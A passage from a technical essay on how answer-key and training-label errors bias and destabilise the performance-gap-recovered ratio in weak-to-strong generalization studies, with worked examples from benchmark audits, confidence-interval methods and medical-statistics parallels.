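ResNet-18, the middle system, is the most accurate on the miskeyed images and matches the key's mistakes least often. Once images without a clear answer are removed, the miskeyed images make up 2.9% of the test, so the faulty labels lower the measured accuracy of AlexNet and NASNet-large by about 1.4 points each and that of ResNet-18 by about 2.2. Suppose a study used systems like AlexNet, ResNet-18 and NASNet-large as its weak baseline, student and ceiling, and the true PGR was 0.50. The observed PGR would be about 0.46 if the true gap between baseline and ceiling was 20 points, and about 0.30 if it was 4 points. The effect is a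 milder version of the one in examples (a) and (b).

The pattern may partly reflect how the researchers found the images. A ResNet-50 picked out the suspicious labels and proposed the corrections, which favors classifiers that resemble it. It gave the original wrong label on only 13.5% of these images. In Guo's data, where humans relabeled everything, a ResNet-50 disagreed with the original label on about a quarter of all images, and 28% of those images were mislabeled. Mislabeled images where it disagreed with the label therefore made up about 7% of the test. Since 11.1% of all labels were wrong, it must have matched the wrong label on the remaining 4%, which is over a third of the mislabeled images. The two studies define a wrong label differently, but a search that starts from a model's disagreements with the answer key will find few of the mistakes that the model and the key share.

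Models can also share the answer key's mistakes on a test with only two possible answers. POPE asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a picture. *RePOPE* (2025) relabeled it and scored the same models on both sets of labels. Under the new labels, the number of false "yes" answers on one subset almost doubled for most models, because the old key had listed the same absent objects as present. Some of the top-ranked models fell to the bottom.

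For language models, there's more evidence that stronger systems disagree with the key where it is wrong. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) collected 114 models' answers to 20,986 multiple-choice and preference questions. They estimated each model's general ability and tested whether the chance of giving the listed answer to each question rises or falls with ability. It should rise if the key is right. For 874 questions, about 5% of those they could analyze, the answers fitted a falling curve, on which the strongest models never give the listed answer, better than a rising one. A model that aggregated several other models' judgments classified 81% of these questions as mislabeled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the rest.

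If the key really is wrong on those questions, strong systems have a higher d than weak ones and G_E is positive, as in example (c). The share was under 1% for multiple-choice versions of two mathematics benchmarks but 32% for the hard chat questions in RM-Bench, a test of preference judgments. Land and Bikel warn that strong models sometimes converge on a tempting wrong answer, which looks the same in the data as an error in the key.

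They also found one exception, a highly ranked reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer). It gave the listed answer on 78% of the suspect preference questions, compared with 38% for similar models. Its developers had trained it on 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, so it may have seen some of the faulty labels or others like them. A model like this, used as the ceiling, would gain points from errors in the answer key, as in example (a).

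The closest thing to a direct test of PGR comes from a different task, identifying which dictionary sense of a word a sentence uses. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) scored eleven systems' answers to 4,861 items against the original key, a 2022 revision, and their own correction of that revision. For their correction, three lexicographers independently reviewed the disputed items, and a label changed only if two of them agreed. Since the systems' answers stayed the same, every change in score comes from the key.

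The paper doesn't calculate PGR, but its scores are enough to do so for any three systems. BEM, ESCHER, ConSeC and SANDWiCH are older-style systems trained specifically for this task, and the "most frequent sense" baseline always chooses the most common meaning.

| Weak baseline, student, ceiling | Scores, original key | Scores, latest key | PGR, original key | PGR, latest key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
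| BEM, ConSeC, GPT-5.5 | 76.6, 81.8, 85.4 | 79.7, 84.9, 95.6 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5 | 76.2, 82.2, 85.4 | 82.7, 90.7, 95.6 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Most frequent sense, BEM, ConSeC | 58.9, 76.6, 81.8 | 61.6, 79.7, 84.9 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The same arithmetic applies to the systems in the table, although these aren't weak-to-strong experiments because no system learned from another's labels. In the first row, the weak baseline and the student each gain 3.1 points from the corrected key, while the ceiling gains 10.2. The student's lead over the weak baseline stays the same, but the gap between the weak baseline and the ceiling almost doubles, so the original key made PGR far too high. In the other two rows, the corrections change the systems' scores by more similar amounts, and the ratio hardly changes.

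Example (c) also has a real counterpart here. SANDWiCH scored 86.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 85.4% against the original key, compared with 85.2% and 95.6% against the latest key. A study that used SANDWiCH as its weak baseline and GPT-5.5 as its ceiling would have had a negative baseline gap under the original key, purely because of errors in that key.

A system's d − e equals its gain from the last correction divided by the share of items that the correction changed. The lexicographers changed 211 labels, or 4.3% of the items, and GPT-5.5 gained 3.8 points. So on the changed items, GPT-5.5 gave the new answer about 88 percentage points more often than the old one. The difference was about 39 points for GPT-4o-mini, 16 for ConSeC, 9 for BEM and −21 for SANDWiCH, so SANDWiCH gave the old, wrong answer more often than the right one.

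These figures probably make GPT-5.5 look better than it is, because the lexicographers reviewed only items on which a panel built around that model disputed the 2022 key. Mistakes that GPT-5.5 shared with the key would have stayed in the key. But the main result doesn't depend on this. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released after the panel had made its selection, gained 3.3 points from the same correction. With Claude Fable 5 as the ceiling in the first row, PGR falls from 0.58 to 0.34.

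Correcting a benchmark can also raise the ratio. Ansari and colleagues had experts check all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, a set of problems in condensed matter theory. The experts repaired 29 and dropped one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 50.5% to 78.1%, Claude Fable 5's from 53.5% to 85.2%, and GPT-5.6-Sol's from 61.0% to 87.2%. If Gemini is the weak baseline, Claude the student and GPT the ceiling, PGR rises from 0.29 to 0.78. But this is much weaker evidence than the word-sense table, because the experts rewrote some questions as well as correcting answers, and because Claude's original 3-point lead over Gemini amounts to a question and a half on a 50-question test.

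Which example a real study resembles seems to depend mostly on the ceiling. If the ceiling is a strong general-purpose model that never learned from the dataset's labels, its answers tend to differ from the key where the key is wrong, which makes the study more like (c). In the three-run design of Burns and colleagues, though, the ceiling trains on labels from the same source as the key and may learn the same mistakes, which makes the study more like (a). The audits aren't enough to determine how these two effects balance, and nobody appears to have relabeled the test set of a weak-to-strong or sandwiching study and recalculated its PGR.

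## What happens when the baselines are trained on faulty labels?

In the three-run design, the weak supervisor and the ceiling model both learn from reference labels, so errors in those labels affect both baselines' actual performance. Training errors that weaken the supervisor lower w and widen the baseline gap, while those that weaken the ceiling model lower c and narrow the gap, sometimes so far that the student beats the ceiling and PGR exceeds 1. The ceiling model can also learn the annotators' recurring mistakes. It is then marked correct for repeating those mistakes in the test labels, which makes the gap look wider than it is.

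### A badly trained weak supervisor

Suppose that with clean training labels the weak supervisor, the student and the strong ceiling would have true scores of 70%, 80% and 90%, for a PGR of 0.5. If errors in the supervisor's training labels lower its score by 4 points, the gap between supervisor and ceiling grows from 20 points to 24. The effect on PGR depends on how many points the student loses, since it learns from the supervisor's output. PGR rises to 14/24, or 0.58, if the student loses none, stays at 0.5 if it loses 2, and falls to 10/24, or 0.42, if it loses 4. More generally, if the PGR with clean labels is P and the supervisor loses a points, PGR rises when the student loses less than (1 − P)a points and falls when it loses more.

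The weak supervisor stands for a flawed human overseer, so training it on faulty labels arguably tests a worse overseer rather than introducing a measurement error. The faulty labels become a problem when researchers attribute the supervisor's mistakes to its small size, or compare tasks whose training labels differ in quality.

### Which errors does a student copy?

How much the student loses depends on whether it can learn the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues tested this in an appendix to their 2023 paper, using weak labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different ways.

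The researchers began with a simplified experiment on SciQ, a set of science questions. A language model turned each question into a long list of numbers, and the supervisor and the student were both linear classifiers trained on these lists. The supervisor used only the first part of each list, while the student used all of it and could therefore reproduce any mistake the supervisor made. It reproduced most of them and scored little better than the supervisor. The researchers then took the true labels and flipped some at random until their accuracy matched that of the supervisor's labels. A student trained on these labels was much more accurate than the labels themselves. Finally, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 numbers, and the student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor, because it averaged out the random errors but still learned the supervisor's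 own mistakes.

A second experiment used full language models on three datasets, with six sets of weak labels for each. One set came from a real weak supervisor. For the other five, the researchers flipped true labels until the error rate matched the supervisor's, choosing one of the following:

- random items
- the items with the longest prompts
- the items with the shortest prompts
- the items on which the ceiling model was least confident
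- the items that the ceiling model got right with the most confidence

PGR varied widely between sets of weak labels that were equally accurate. Students trained on labels with random flips often kept improving throughout training. When the flips were on the longest prompts, students learned the errors much faster than they learned a real supervisor's errors.

In the last experiment, the researchers added the weak model's verdict to every prompt, so the student could imitate it just by repeating it. With plain training, the mean PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original prompts to 0.002 ± 0.003. Adding the training term that reinforces a student's confident answers raised the mean only slightly, to 0.046 ± 0.108, compared with about 0.8 on the original prompts.

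All of this varies the supervision rather than the reference, so it doesn't directly show how a faulty reference affects PGR. But a ceiling model trained on human labels is much like a student trained on weak labels. Given enough data, it should average out the annotators' random errors, but it should also learn their systematic ones.

### A weakened ceiling

If the ceiling model has too few examples to average out the errors in its labels, it scores lower than it could have, and PGR is too high. In the example with scores of 70%, 80% and 90%, a ceiling that reaches only 84% raises PGR from 0.50 to 0.71, and one that reaches only 78% raises it to 1.25.

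Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, give some idea of how much training errors lower accuracy. They trained models to pick the less harmful of two replies, and swapped the weak supervisor's verdicts on 10% to 50% of about 4,000 training pairs. With GPT-2-Base as supervisor and the standard training method, a GPT-2-Large student scored 94.0% with 10% of the verdicts swapped, 91.3% with 30% and 84.7% with 40%. The smaller GPT-2-Medium had already dropped from 90.1% to 81.6% with 30% swapped. These results come from single runs and are for students, not ceiling models, but a ceiling model trained on labels with similar errors would face the same difficulty. Accuracies in the main comparison on this task were roughly between 92% and 98%, so a 3-point drop in the ceiling could remove most of the gap between the baselines.

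A similar ratio shows the effect more directly. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, asked how well a model does on hard questions after training only on easy ones. They define the supervision gap recovered as

(easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

All three scores are accuracies on hard test questions. The lower baseline is the model's score without any training examples, so errors in training labels can't affect it. The ceiling is the same model's score after training on hard questions. The ratio was usually between 70% and 100%, which suggests that easy examples are nearly as useful as hard ones.

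The ceiling in this ratio depends on labels for hard questions, which people are more likely to get wrong. Hase and colleagues cite estimates of expert accuracy of 89.8% on MMLU and at most 72% on difficult graduate-level science questions. They therefore tested what happens when some share of the easy training questions and twice that share of the hard ones are mislabeled. On college-level science and mathematics questions from MMLU, training on easy questions gave better results than training on hard ones once the error rates reached about 10% for easy labels and 20% for hard labels.

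At that point the ratio passes 100%, as long as the ceiling still beats the untrained model. The worse labels have lowered the performance of both easy training and the ceiling, but the ceiling has lost more. The models in this experiment had only 160 training examples, which is very few for averaging out errors in a fifth of the labels, so a ceiling trained on tens of thousands of examples should lose less.

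A PGR above 1 does not prove that the ceiling's labels were faulty. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a PGR of 120.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The weak model scored 74.8%, the student 81.5% and the ceiling 80.4%. The student learned from solutions written by models. The researchers sampled ten solutions to each question and kept the questions on which most of the ten agreed. They then had the partly trained student answer the discarded questions and filtered its answers in the same way. The ceiling learned from the dataset's own solutions. Mistakes in those solutions could have lowered its score, but so could their style, if models learn more easily from solutions written by other models.

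Chance is another possible explanation. The student beat the ceiling by 15 of 1,319 questions, with the best of several filter settings. On MATH, a harder set, Shi and colleagues scored 13 settings with DeepSeek models on both a 500-question test and a much larger one. Seven settings recovered more than 100% of the performance gap on the small test, and three did on the large one. The setting that did best on the small test recovered 127% there and 107% on the large test. Chance therefore seems to explain much of the excess over 100%, though perhaps not all of it.

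### A ceiling that learns the annotators' habits

Suppose annotators who compare two replies tend to choose the longer one, even when the shorter one is better. A large model trained on thousands of their choices will probably learn to do the same. If the same annotators also labeled the test set, these mistakes count as correct answers for the ceiling, and the bias formula gives a PGR that is too low unless the student has also learned to choose longer replies.

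Suppose the weak baseline scores 60% against the key and the ceiling scores 70%, but only 5 points of that 10-point gap are real. The other 5 come from the ceiling learning the annotators' habits. A student that recovers 4 of the real points and none of the others scores 64%, so its PGR is 4/10, or 0.4. Its PGR on the real gap would be 4/5, or 0.8. On a true-or-false test, a 5% error rate in the key is enough to produce this if the ceiling repeats every error and the weak baseline and student each repeat half.

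More generally, let R be the real part of the gap and H the part due to habit. If the student recovers a share r of the real part and a share h of the habit, then

observed PGR = (rR + hH) / (R + H)

PGR therefore moves away from r, the share that matters, and towards h. It moves further when the habit accounts for more of the gap.

The gap widens in this way only if the large model learns the habit better than the small one does. A preference for long replies is simple, so a small supervisor would probably learn it too, and then both baselines would gain equally and the gap would stay the same size. PGR can still be wrong in that case, because the student may learn less of the habit than its supervisor did. Suppose the true scores are 60% for the supervisor, 64% for the student and 65% for the large baseline, and the habit adds 5 points to both baselines but only 2 to the student. The observed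 scores are then 65%, 66% and 70%, and PGR is 0.2 instead of 0.8.

RewardBench, a test for reward models, has had a similar problem. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that GPT-4 chose the better reply for some of the test's hard chat questions, which favors reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. A ceiling model trained on those preferences would get credit for matching GPT-4's labels, including the wrong ones.

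### Could faulty labels explain the poor reward-modeling result?

The low PGR that Burns and colleagues found on the ChatGPT task is a good test case. With plain training, it was about 10% and almost never exceeded 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student.

Random errors in the test labels can't explain the low ratios alone. There may well be many such errors, since the best ceiling models agreed with the labelers on only about 70% of comparisons, which is what a perfect judge would score if 30% of the labels were randomly wrong. But random errors cancel in the ratio. Chance variation would make some ratios too high and others too low, whereas the ratios were low for almost every pair of models.

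Random errors in the training labels don't explain a low PGR well either. They raise PGR when they weaken the ceiling, though they can lower it when they weaken the supervisor. If the student loses as many points as the supervisor, the numerator stays the same and only the gap between supervisor and ceiling grows. That gap would then have to become eight times as wide to bring PGR down from 0.8 to 0.1.

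Annotator habits that a model can learn could produce such a low ratio, but only if they made up most of the observed gap. If the student recovered half of the real gap and none of the gap due to habit, habit would have to account for 80% of the observed gap to give a PGR of 0.1. If the student recovered 80% of the real gap, habit would have to account for 87.5% of the observed gap. Habit may still explain part of the shortfall. It's also debatable whether a habit counts as an error here. If the aim is to predict what these labelers like, a preference for long replies is part of the correct answer, and the low PGR is accurate.

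Burns and colleagues suggest instead that a pretrained model may have no clear internal representation of which reply people would prefer, so weak labels have little to bring out. To test this, they first trained the models on the text of the same conversations, without the human ratings. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, a large improvement on 10%, even though they compared the students with ceilings that had received the same extra training. This is the best direct evidence for any of the explanations.

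The students may also have copied their supervisors' mistakes. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell. Stopping training when accuracy peaked, which requires the reference labels, raised PGR by only about 5 points. So copying late in training explains little of the shortfall, though students may already have learned many of the supervisor's mistakes by then. The researchers list the contrast with the language tasks as an open question.

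More recent results are evidence against annotator habit as a general explanation for low PGR. Wen and colleagues built three tests, which covered chat preferences, checking mathematical solutions and checking code. Most human-tuned methods reached a PGR of only about 0.2. An annotator's taste doesn't determine whether a mathematical solution is right, so a low PGR on that test can be explained without annotator habit. However, the researchers designed all three tests to be difficult.

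Their AI agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on the chat-preference test. If habit had made up seven-eighths of the gap and the students couldn't learn it, no method could have scored above 0.125. But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, so they may have favored methods that happened to match habits in the key. Also, when the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, with a different preference dataset, it gained only half a point, which is within the noise. The researchers suspect they didn't draw out the larger model's preferences properly. Neither result shows what was in the ChatGPT data, which OpenAI has not released.

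### How far do annotators agree about preferences?

The training data for that chat test came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public datasets from NVIDIA. Both have several annotators per item, so we can measure how much the annotators agree. The usual measure is weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

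Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had annotators rate each reply's helpfulness on a five-point scale. Agreement was modest at first, but it rose after they clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and kept only the three closest ratings for each reply. It rose again after they dropped items that still drew strong disagreement. In total, they excluded about half of all annotations. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) adds direct comparisons between pairs of replies, with similar filtering, and HelpSteer3 follows the same procedure. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) instead compares individual annotators' preferences between two replies, for HelpSteer2 and another dataset, MultiPref, and finds much lower agreement.

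| Dataset and judgment | Annotations included | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness ratings | As first collected | 0.465 |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness ratings | After quality control | 0.706 |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness ratings | After also dropping items with strong disagreement | 0.791 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, direct comparisons | Three closest, without strong disagreement | 0.843 |
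| HelpSteer3, direct comparisons | Three closest, without strong disagreement | 0.890 |
| HelpSteer2, preferences inferred from ratings | Individual annotators | 0.389 |
| MultiPref, preferences | Individual annotators | 0.268 |

The values are high partly because the filtering keeps only the three most similar judgments, which is bound to increase agreement. They measure how consistent the remaining labels are, not how often two people would agree about a new pair of replies.

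A rough calculation converts these kappa values into possible error rates for the key. Suppose two annotators choose between two replies, each reply is equally often the better one, and each annotator independently makes a random mistake with probability e. Then kappa is (1 − 2e)². A kappa of 0.389 corresponds to each annotator being wrong about 19% of the time, and a majority vote of three annotators being wrong about 9% of the time. A kappa of 0.890 corresponds to each annotator being wrong about 3% of the time. The published values come from scales with more than two steps, so these percentages are only a guide.

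The calculation also assumes that all disagreement comes from independent errors. Annotators who share a habit make the same errors, and this agreement raises kappa. Filtering out annotators who disagree with the rest removes many random errors, which mostly cancel in PGR. It leaves the errors caused by shared habits, which do not cancel. A high kappa is therefore weak evidence that PGR is unbiased.

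HelpSteer3 used one company's annotators for general, science and coding questions and another's for questions in languages other than English. The first group mostly gave firm preferences, while the second more often judged the two replies nearly equal. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its annotators to make stronger judgments, though the multilingual questions may also have been easier. The difference is in how strongly annotators preferred a reply, not in which reply they chose, so it needn't make any label wrong. The preference for long replies used as an example above seems to be weak in this kind of data, since the correlation between a reply's length and its helpfulness rating in HelpSteer2 is only 0.08.

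## Why does a small baseline gap make the ratio unstable?

PGR divides by the baseline gap, so an error in any of the scores changes PGR more when the gap is small. One point of error in the student score moves PGR by 0.05 if the gap is 20 points and by 0.25 if it is 4 points. Random errors in the answer key also make PGR less stable, even though they don't bias it, because they shrink the observed gap and leave the noise about as large as before. If the gap is small enough, the data may not rule out any value of PGR.

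### How far an error in each score moves PGR

Write P for PGR. Differentiating the formula gives the effect of a small change in each score:

| Score | Change in PGR per unit of change in the score |
|---|---|
| Student, s | 1/G |
| Ceiling, c | −P/G |
| Weak baseline, w | −(1 − P)/G |

The effects of the three scores on PGR add up to zero, since raising every score by the same amount doesn't change PGR. When PGR is between 0 and 1, the student score has the largest effect. As PGR rises within that range, the ceiling score matters more and the weak baseline matters less. If the student recovered none of the gap, PGR is 0 whatever the ceiling score is.

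For small errors in all three scores, the effects simply add:

change in PGR ≈ (change in s − P × change in c − (1 − P) × change in w) / G

The top line is zero under the cancellation condition given earlier for key errors. Whatever doesn't cancel gets divided by G.

A small image experiment by Burns and colleagues provides two real gaps to compare. The weak supervisor, AlexNet, labeled ImageNet photographs. The students were linear classifiers that used features from two DINO models trained on unlabeled images, a ResNet-50 and the larger ViT-B/8. The researchers trained on 40,000 images and tested on another 10,000. The table shows PGR recalculated with a one-point error in one score at a time.

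| | ResNet-50 student | ViT-B/8 student |
|---|---|---|
| w, s, c | 56.6, 60.7, 63.7 | 56.6, 64.2, 74.9 |
| Baseline gap | 7.1 points | 18.3 points |
| Published PGR | 57.8% | 41.5% |
| PGR with c one point lower or higher | 67.2% or 50.6% | 43.9% or 39.4% |
| PGR with s one point lower or higher | 43.7% or 71.8% | 36.1% or 47.0% |
| PGR with w one point lower or higher | 63.0% or 50.8% | 44.6% or 38.2% |

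A one-point error in the ceiling moves the first PGR by 7 to 9 percentage points and the second by only about 2. The error changes PGR more when it makes the ceiling too low, because it then shrinks the denominator. With the smaller gap, even rounding changes the result. The scores in the table give 57.7%, while the published value is 57.8%.

Errors of this size are realistic. If chance affected the three scores independently, a test of 10,000 images would give the first PGR a standard error of about 8 percentage points and the second about 3. The real standard errors should be smaller, because all the systems were tested on the same images and an unusually hard batch lowers all three scores.

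The labels are another source of error, since the test images came from the ImageNet validation set that Guo examined. If faulty labels lowered the student's measured accuracy by 0.8 points more than they lowered each baseline's, as they did for one classifier in Northcutt and colleagues' data, PGR would be about 11 percentage points too low for the ResNet-50 student and about 4 too low for the ViT-B/8 student.

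### Why random key errors cost precision

When two systems take a true-or-false test, an item they answer the same way adds nothing to the difference between their scores, because both are right or both are wrong according to the key. When they disagree, exactly one of them matches the key, so the item adds +1 or −1. A wrong label reverses that sign but can't change the value to 0.

The noise in the score difference therefore depends mainly on how often the two systems disagree. If they disagree on a share D of n items and the observed difference is δ, then

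standard error of the difference = √((D − δ²)/n)

Random errors in the key multiply the gap δ by 1 − 2η, as shown earlier for two-answer questions. They barely change the noise, because the key doesn't affect D and δ² is usually tiny compared with D.

PGR involves three systems, so it needs three rates of disagreement. Let D_sw be the share of items on which the student and the weak baseline disagree, D_cw the same share for the ceiling and the weak baseline, and J the share on which the student and the ceiling both differ from the weak baseline. When the gap is large compared with its own noise,

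standard error of PGR ≈ √((D_sw − 2P·J + P²·D_cw)/n) / ((1 − 2η)G)

Random key errors don't change P either, so nothing under the square root depends on the key. The standard error therefore grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η), and the number of items needed for a given precision grows by the square of that factor.

| Key error rate | Standard error multiplied by | Items needed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
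| 5% | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| 10% | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| 20% | 1.67 | 2.78 |

A set of 1,000 items with 10% random key errors is about as informative as 640 items with a clean key. The loss exceeds 100 items because each item scored backwards also cancels out, on average, one correctly scored item.

The standard error grows less if wrong answers hardly ever match a wrong key, as with long numerical answers. Every system then gets zero on a miskeyed item, so the item adds nothing to the differences between systems. The standard error grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − η), or about 5% for η = 10%, so 1,000 items give the precision of 900. Multiple-choice tests fall between the two cases, depending on how often the systems pick the key's wrong answer.

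Medical trials lose precision in a similar way when they measure outcomes badly. In simulations reported in *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials*, the chance of missing a real treatment effect was 0.2% when the measured outcome tracked the true one with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.8, 2.9% when R² was 0.5, and 31.6% when it was 0.2.

Item-dependent key errors also don't change the disagreement rates on a two-answer test. But they can reverse the observed gap or shrink it to less than 1 − 2η times the true gap, and then they reduce the ratio's precision further, in addition to biasing it.

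### Fieller intervals

The usual confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, works badly for a ratio whose denominator might be close to zero. The standard alternative is the Fieller interval, which E. C. Fieller published in 1940.

The method tests every possible value of PGR and keeps the ones that the data don't reject. Suppose the true PGR is r. Then s − w equals r(c − w), so the quantity

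(s − w) − r(c − w)

is zero. The observed version won't be exactly zero, because of sampling error. But it contains no division, so an ordinary significance test works on it. The 95% Fieller interval consists of every r for which the observed quantity is within 1.96 of its own standard errors from zero.

In symbols, let V_s and V_c be the squared standard errors of s − w and c − w, and let K be their covariance. The interval keeps each r for which

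((s − w) − r(c − w))² ≤ 1.96² × (V_s − 2rK + r²V_c)

On a two-answer test, V_s = (D_sw − (s − w)²)/n, V_c = (D_cw − (c − w)²)/n and K = (J − (s − w)(c − w))/n, where s, w and c are the observed scores. The condition is quadratic in r, so the quadratic formula gives the ends of the interval.

At r = 0, the method tests whether the student differs from the weak baseline, and at r = 1, whether the student differs from the ceiling. When r is very large, the student's gain has little effect compared with r(c − w), so the method in effect tests whether the ceiling differs from the weak baseline. If it finds a difference, it rejects very large values of r and the interval has two ends. If the baselines could be equal, it cannot reject arbitrarily large values of r, so the interval is unbounded.

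The earlier small-gap example has true scores of 86% for the weak baseline, 88% for the student and 90% for the ceiling. Suppose the student and the weak baseline disagree on 8% of items, the ceiling and the weak baseline disagree on 12%, and the student and the ceiling both differ from the weak baseline on 6%. For comparison, the last two rows of the table use true scores of 70%, 80% and 90%, with invented corresponding rates of 20%, 28% and 16%. The true PGR is 0.5 in every row, and each interval assumes that the observed scores equal their expected values.

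| True scores | Items | Key error rate | Observed gap divided by its standard error | 95% Fieller interval for PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86, 88, 90 | 1,000 | 0 | 3.7 | 0.09 to 0.91 |
| 86, 88, 90 | 1,000 | 10% | 2.9 | −0.08 to 1.08 |
| 86, 88, 90 | 300 | 0 | 2.0 | −2.3 to 3.3 |
| 86, 88, 90 | 300 | 10% | 1.6 | every value |
| 70, 80, 90 | 300 | 0 | 7.1 | 0.30 to 0.69 |
| 70, 80, 90 | 300 | 10% | 5.5 | 0.24 to 0.74 |

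With 1,000 items and a clean key, researchers can conclude that the student beat its supervisor and fell short of the ceiling, but not much more. If 10% of the key is wrong, even completely at random, the interval for the same models includes both 0 and 1, so researchers can't conclude either.

In this example, with 300 items and a clean key, the gap is barely distinguishable from zero and the ratio's confidence interval is too wide to be useful. With 10% key errors, the gap falls below 1.96 standard errors and the interval becomes unbounded. The gap needs about 285 items to reach 1.96 standard errors with a clean key, and about 447 with 10% key errors. A 20-point gap measured on 300 items gives a more precise estimate of the ratio than a 4-point gap measured on 1,000.

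An unbounded interval can still exclude some values. Suppose the student gained 5 points and the observed gap is 1 point, each with an independent standard error of 1 point. The ceiling may be slightly above or slightly below the weak baseline, so PGR may be large and positive or large and negative. But the student clearly gained, so PGR can't be near zero. The Fieller method excludes only the values between about −5.0 and 1.5.

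Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios* that if a method always gives a finite interval for a ratio, its real confidence level can fall arbitrarily far below the stated 95%. The only exception is when the true denominator is known beforehand to be some distance from zero. Even then, the finite interval in *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) is guaranteed to be valid in small samples only up to a certain confidence level, which depends on the sample size.

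One of Franz's examples comes from a published experiment whose denominator was only just significant. Fieller's method gave an upper confidence limit of 498 for the ratio, while all the other methods gave limits below 10.

Simpler methods, such as the delta method and the ordinary bootstrap, are fine when the denominator is far enough from zero. The delta method treats the ratio as approximately linear, and the ordinary bootstrap recalculates it on many random resamples of the data. Franz recommends these methods only if the denominator is more than three times its standard error. The first row of the table passes this test, and the second just fails it. For the first row, the delta method gives an interval of 0.15 to 0.85, which is somewhat too narrow but not badly wrong.

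Franz also warns against reporting a ratio only when its interval is bounded. The method's 95% confidence level applies to all its intervals, including the unbounded ones. If those are left out, the confidence level of the rest can be arbitrarily low. Researchers who drop tasks because the observed gap is small make a similar selection.

The Fieller method treats the score differences as normally distributed, which is only a rough approximation when two systems disagree on 24 items out of 300. Franz describes a special bootstrap that resamples the test statistic instead of the ratio. It handles non-normal data better and, like the Fieller method, can produce unbounded intervals. Neither method corrects for bias, so if the key's errors favor one system, the interval is centered in the wrong place.

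### Why the ratio has no mean

If the observed gap follows a normal distribution, PGR has no mean or variance, however large the true gap is. A normal distribution gives some probability to values right next to zero, and dividing by a gap that small makes the ratio extremely large in magnitude.

The ratio has no mean, because observed gaps near zero make its average size infinite. An observed gap between 0.25 and 0.5 hundredths of a point is about half as likely as one between 0.5 and 1 hundredths, because the range is half as wide. But gaps in the smaller range are half as large, so the ratio is about twice as big. The two ranges therefore add about the same amount to the average size of the ratio. The next range, from 0.125 to 0.25 hundredths, also adds about that amount, as does each range after it. There are infinitely many such ranges, so the total is infinite.

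In the worst case, averaging the ratio over repeated experiments doesn't make it more precise. When the numerator and the denominator are independent normal variables with means of zero, the ratio has a Cauchy distribution. Franz points out that the average of many Cauchy values has the same distribution as a single one.

On a real test with 1,000 items, the observed gap is a multiple of 0.1 points, so it can't be arbitrarily small, but it can be exactly zero, which leaves PGR undefined. The chance that the baselines come out equal or reversed depends on how many standard errors separate the expected gap from zero. In the small-gap example with 1,000 items and a clean key, this would happen about once in 8,000 tests, so the missing mean has little practical effect. With 300 items and 10% key errors, it would happen about once in 18 tests, and a few extreme ratios could dominate any average.

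### Advice from medical statistics

Medical researchers have used ratios with the same structure for decades, and have run into the same trouble. In a clinical trial, it may take years to find out whether a drug prevents heart attacks. A blood test that captures the drug's benefit would give the answer sooner. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, proposed measuring how much of the benefit such a test accounts for:

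proportion explained = 1 − (effect adjusted for the blood test) / (total effect)

Substituting c − w for the total effect and c − s for the adjusted effect gives PGR.

Freedman and colleagues used the example of a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 men. The drug's total effect on the log odds of heart disease was −0.261, with a standard error of 0.122. Adjusting for cholesterol levels after one year reduced the effect to −0.131, so cholesterol explained about 50% of the total effect. The 95% Fieller interval for this proportion ran from 0.07 to 5.91, which they called too wide to convey any useful information.

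A trial with thousands of patients could not estimate the ratio precisely because the total effect was only 2.1 standard errors from zero. The gap in the 300-item example with a clean key is about as many standard errors from zero. The trial still showed that cholesterol explained some of the effect, since the drop from −0.261 to −0.131 was statistically significant. Similarly, a PGR study can provide good evidence that the student beat its supervisor but very little information about what share of the gap it recovered.

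They advised that the total effect should be at least 4 standard errors from zero, which is a minimum for fairly coarse conclusions. The table gives the chance that the whole 95% interval lies above one half, or above three quarters, if the blood test explains the whole effect and the adjusted and unadjusted estimates have a correlation of 0.9, as in the cholesterol trial.

| Total effect divided by its standard error | Chance of showing that at least half is explained | Chance of showing that at least three quarters is explained |
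|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | 9% |
| 4 | 92% | 25% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 48% |
| 8 | 100% | 73% |

For PGR, the advice would mean having a baseline gap of at least 4 standard errors. To reach that, the small-gap example would need about 1,180 items with a clean key and about 1,860 with 10% key errors. But even a student with a true PGR of 1 would often fail to show a PGR above 0.75 on such a test. The exact chances depend on how often the systems disagree, so the table is only a guide for PGR.

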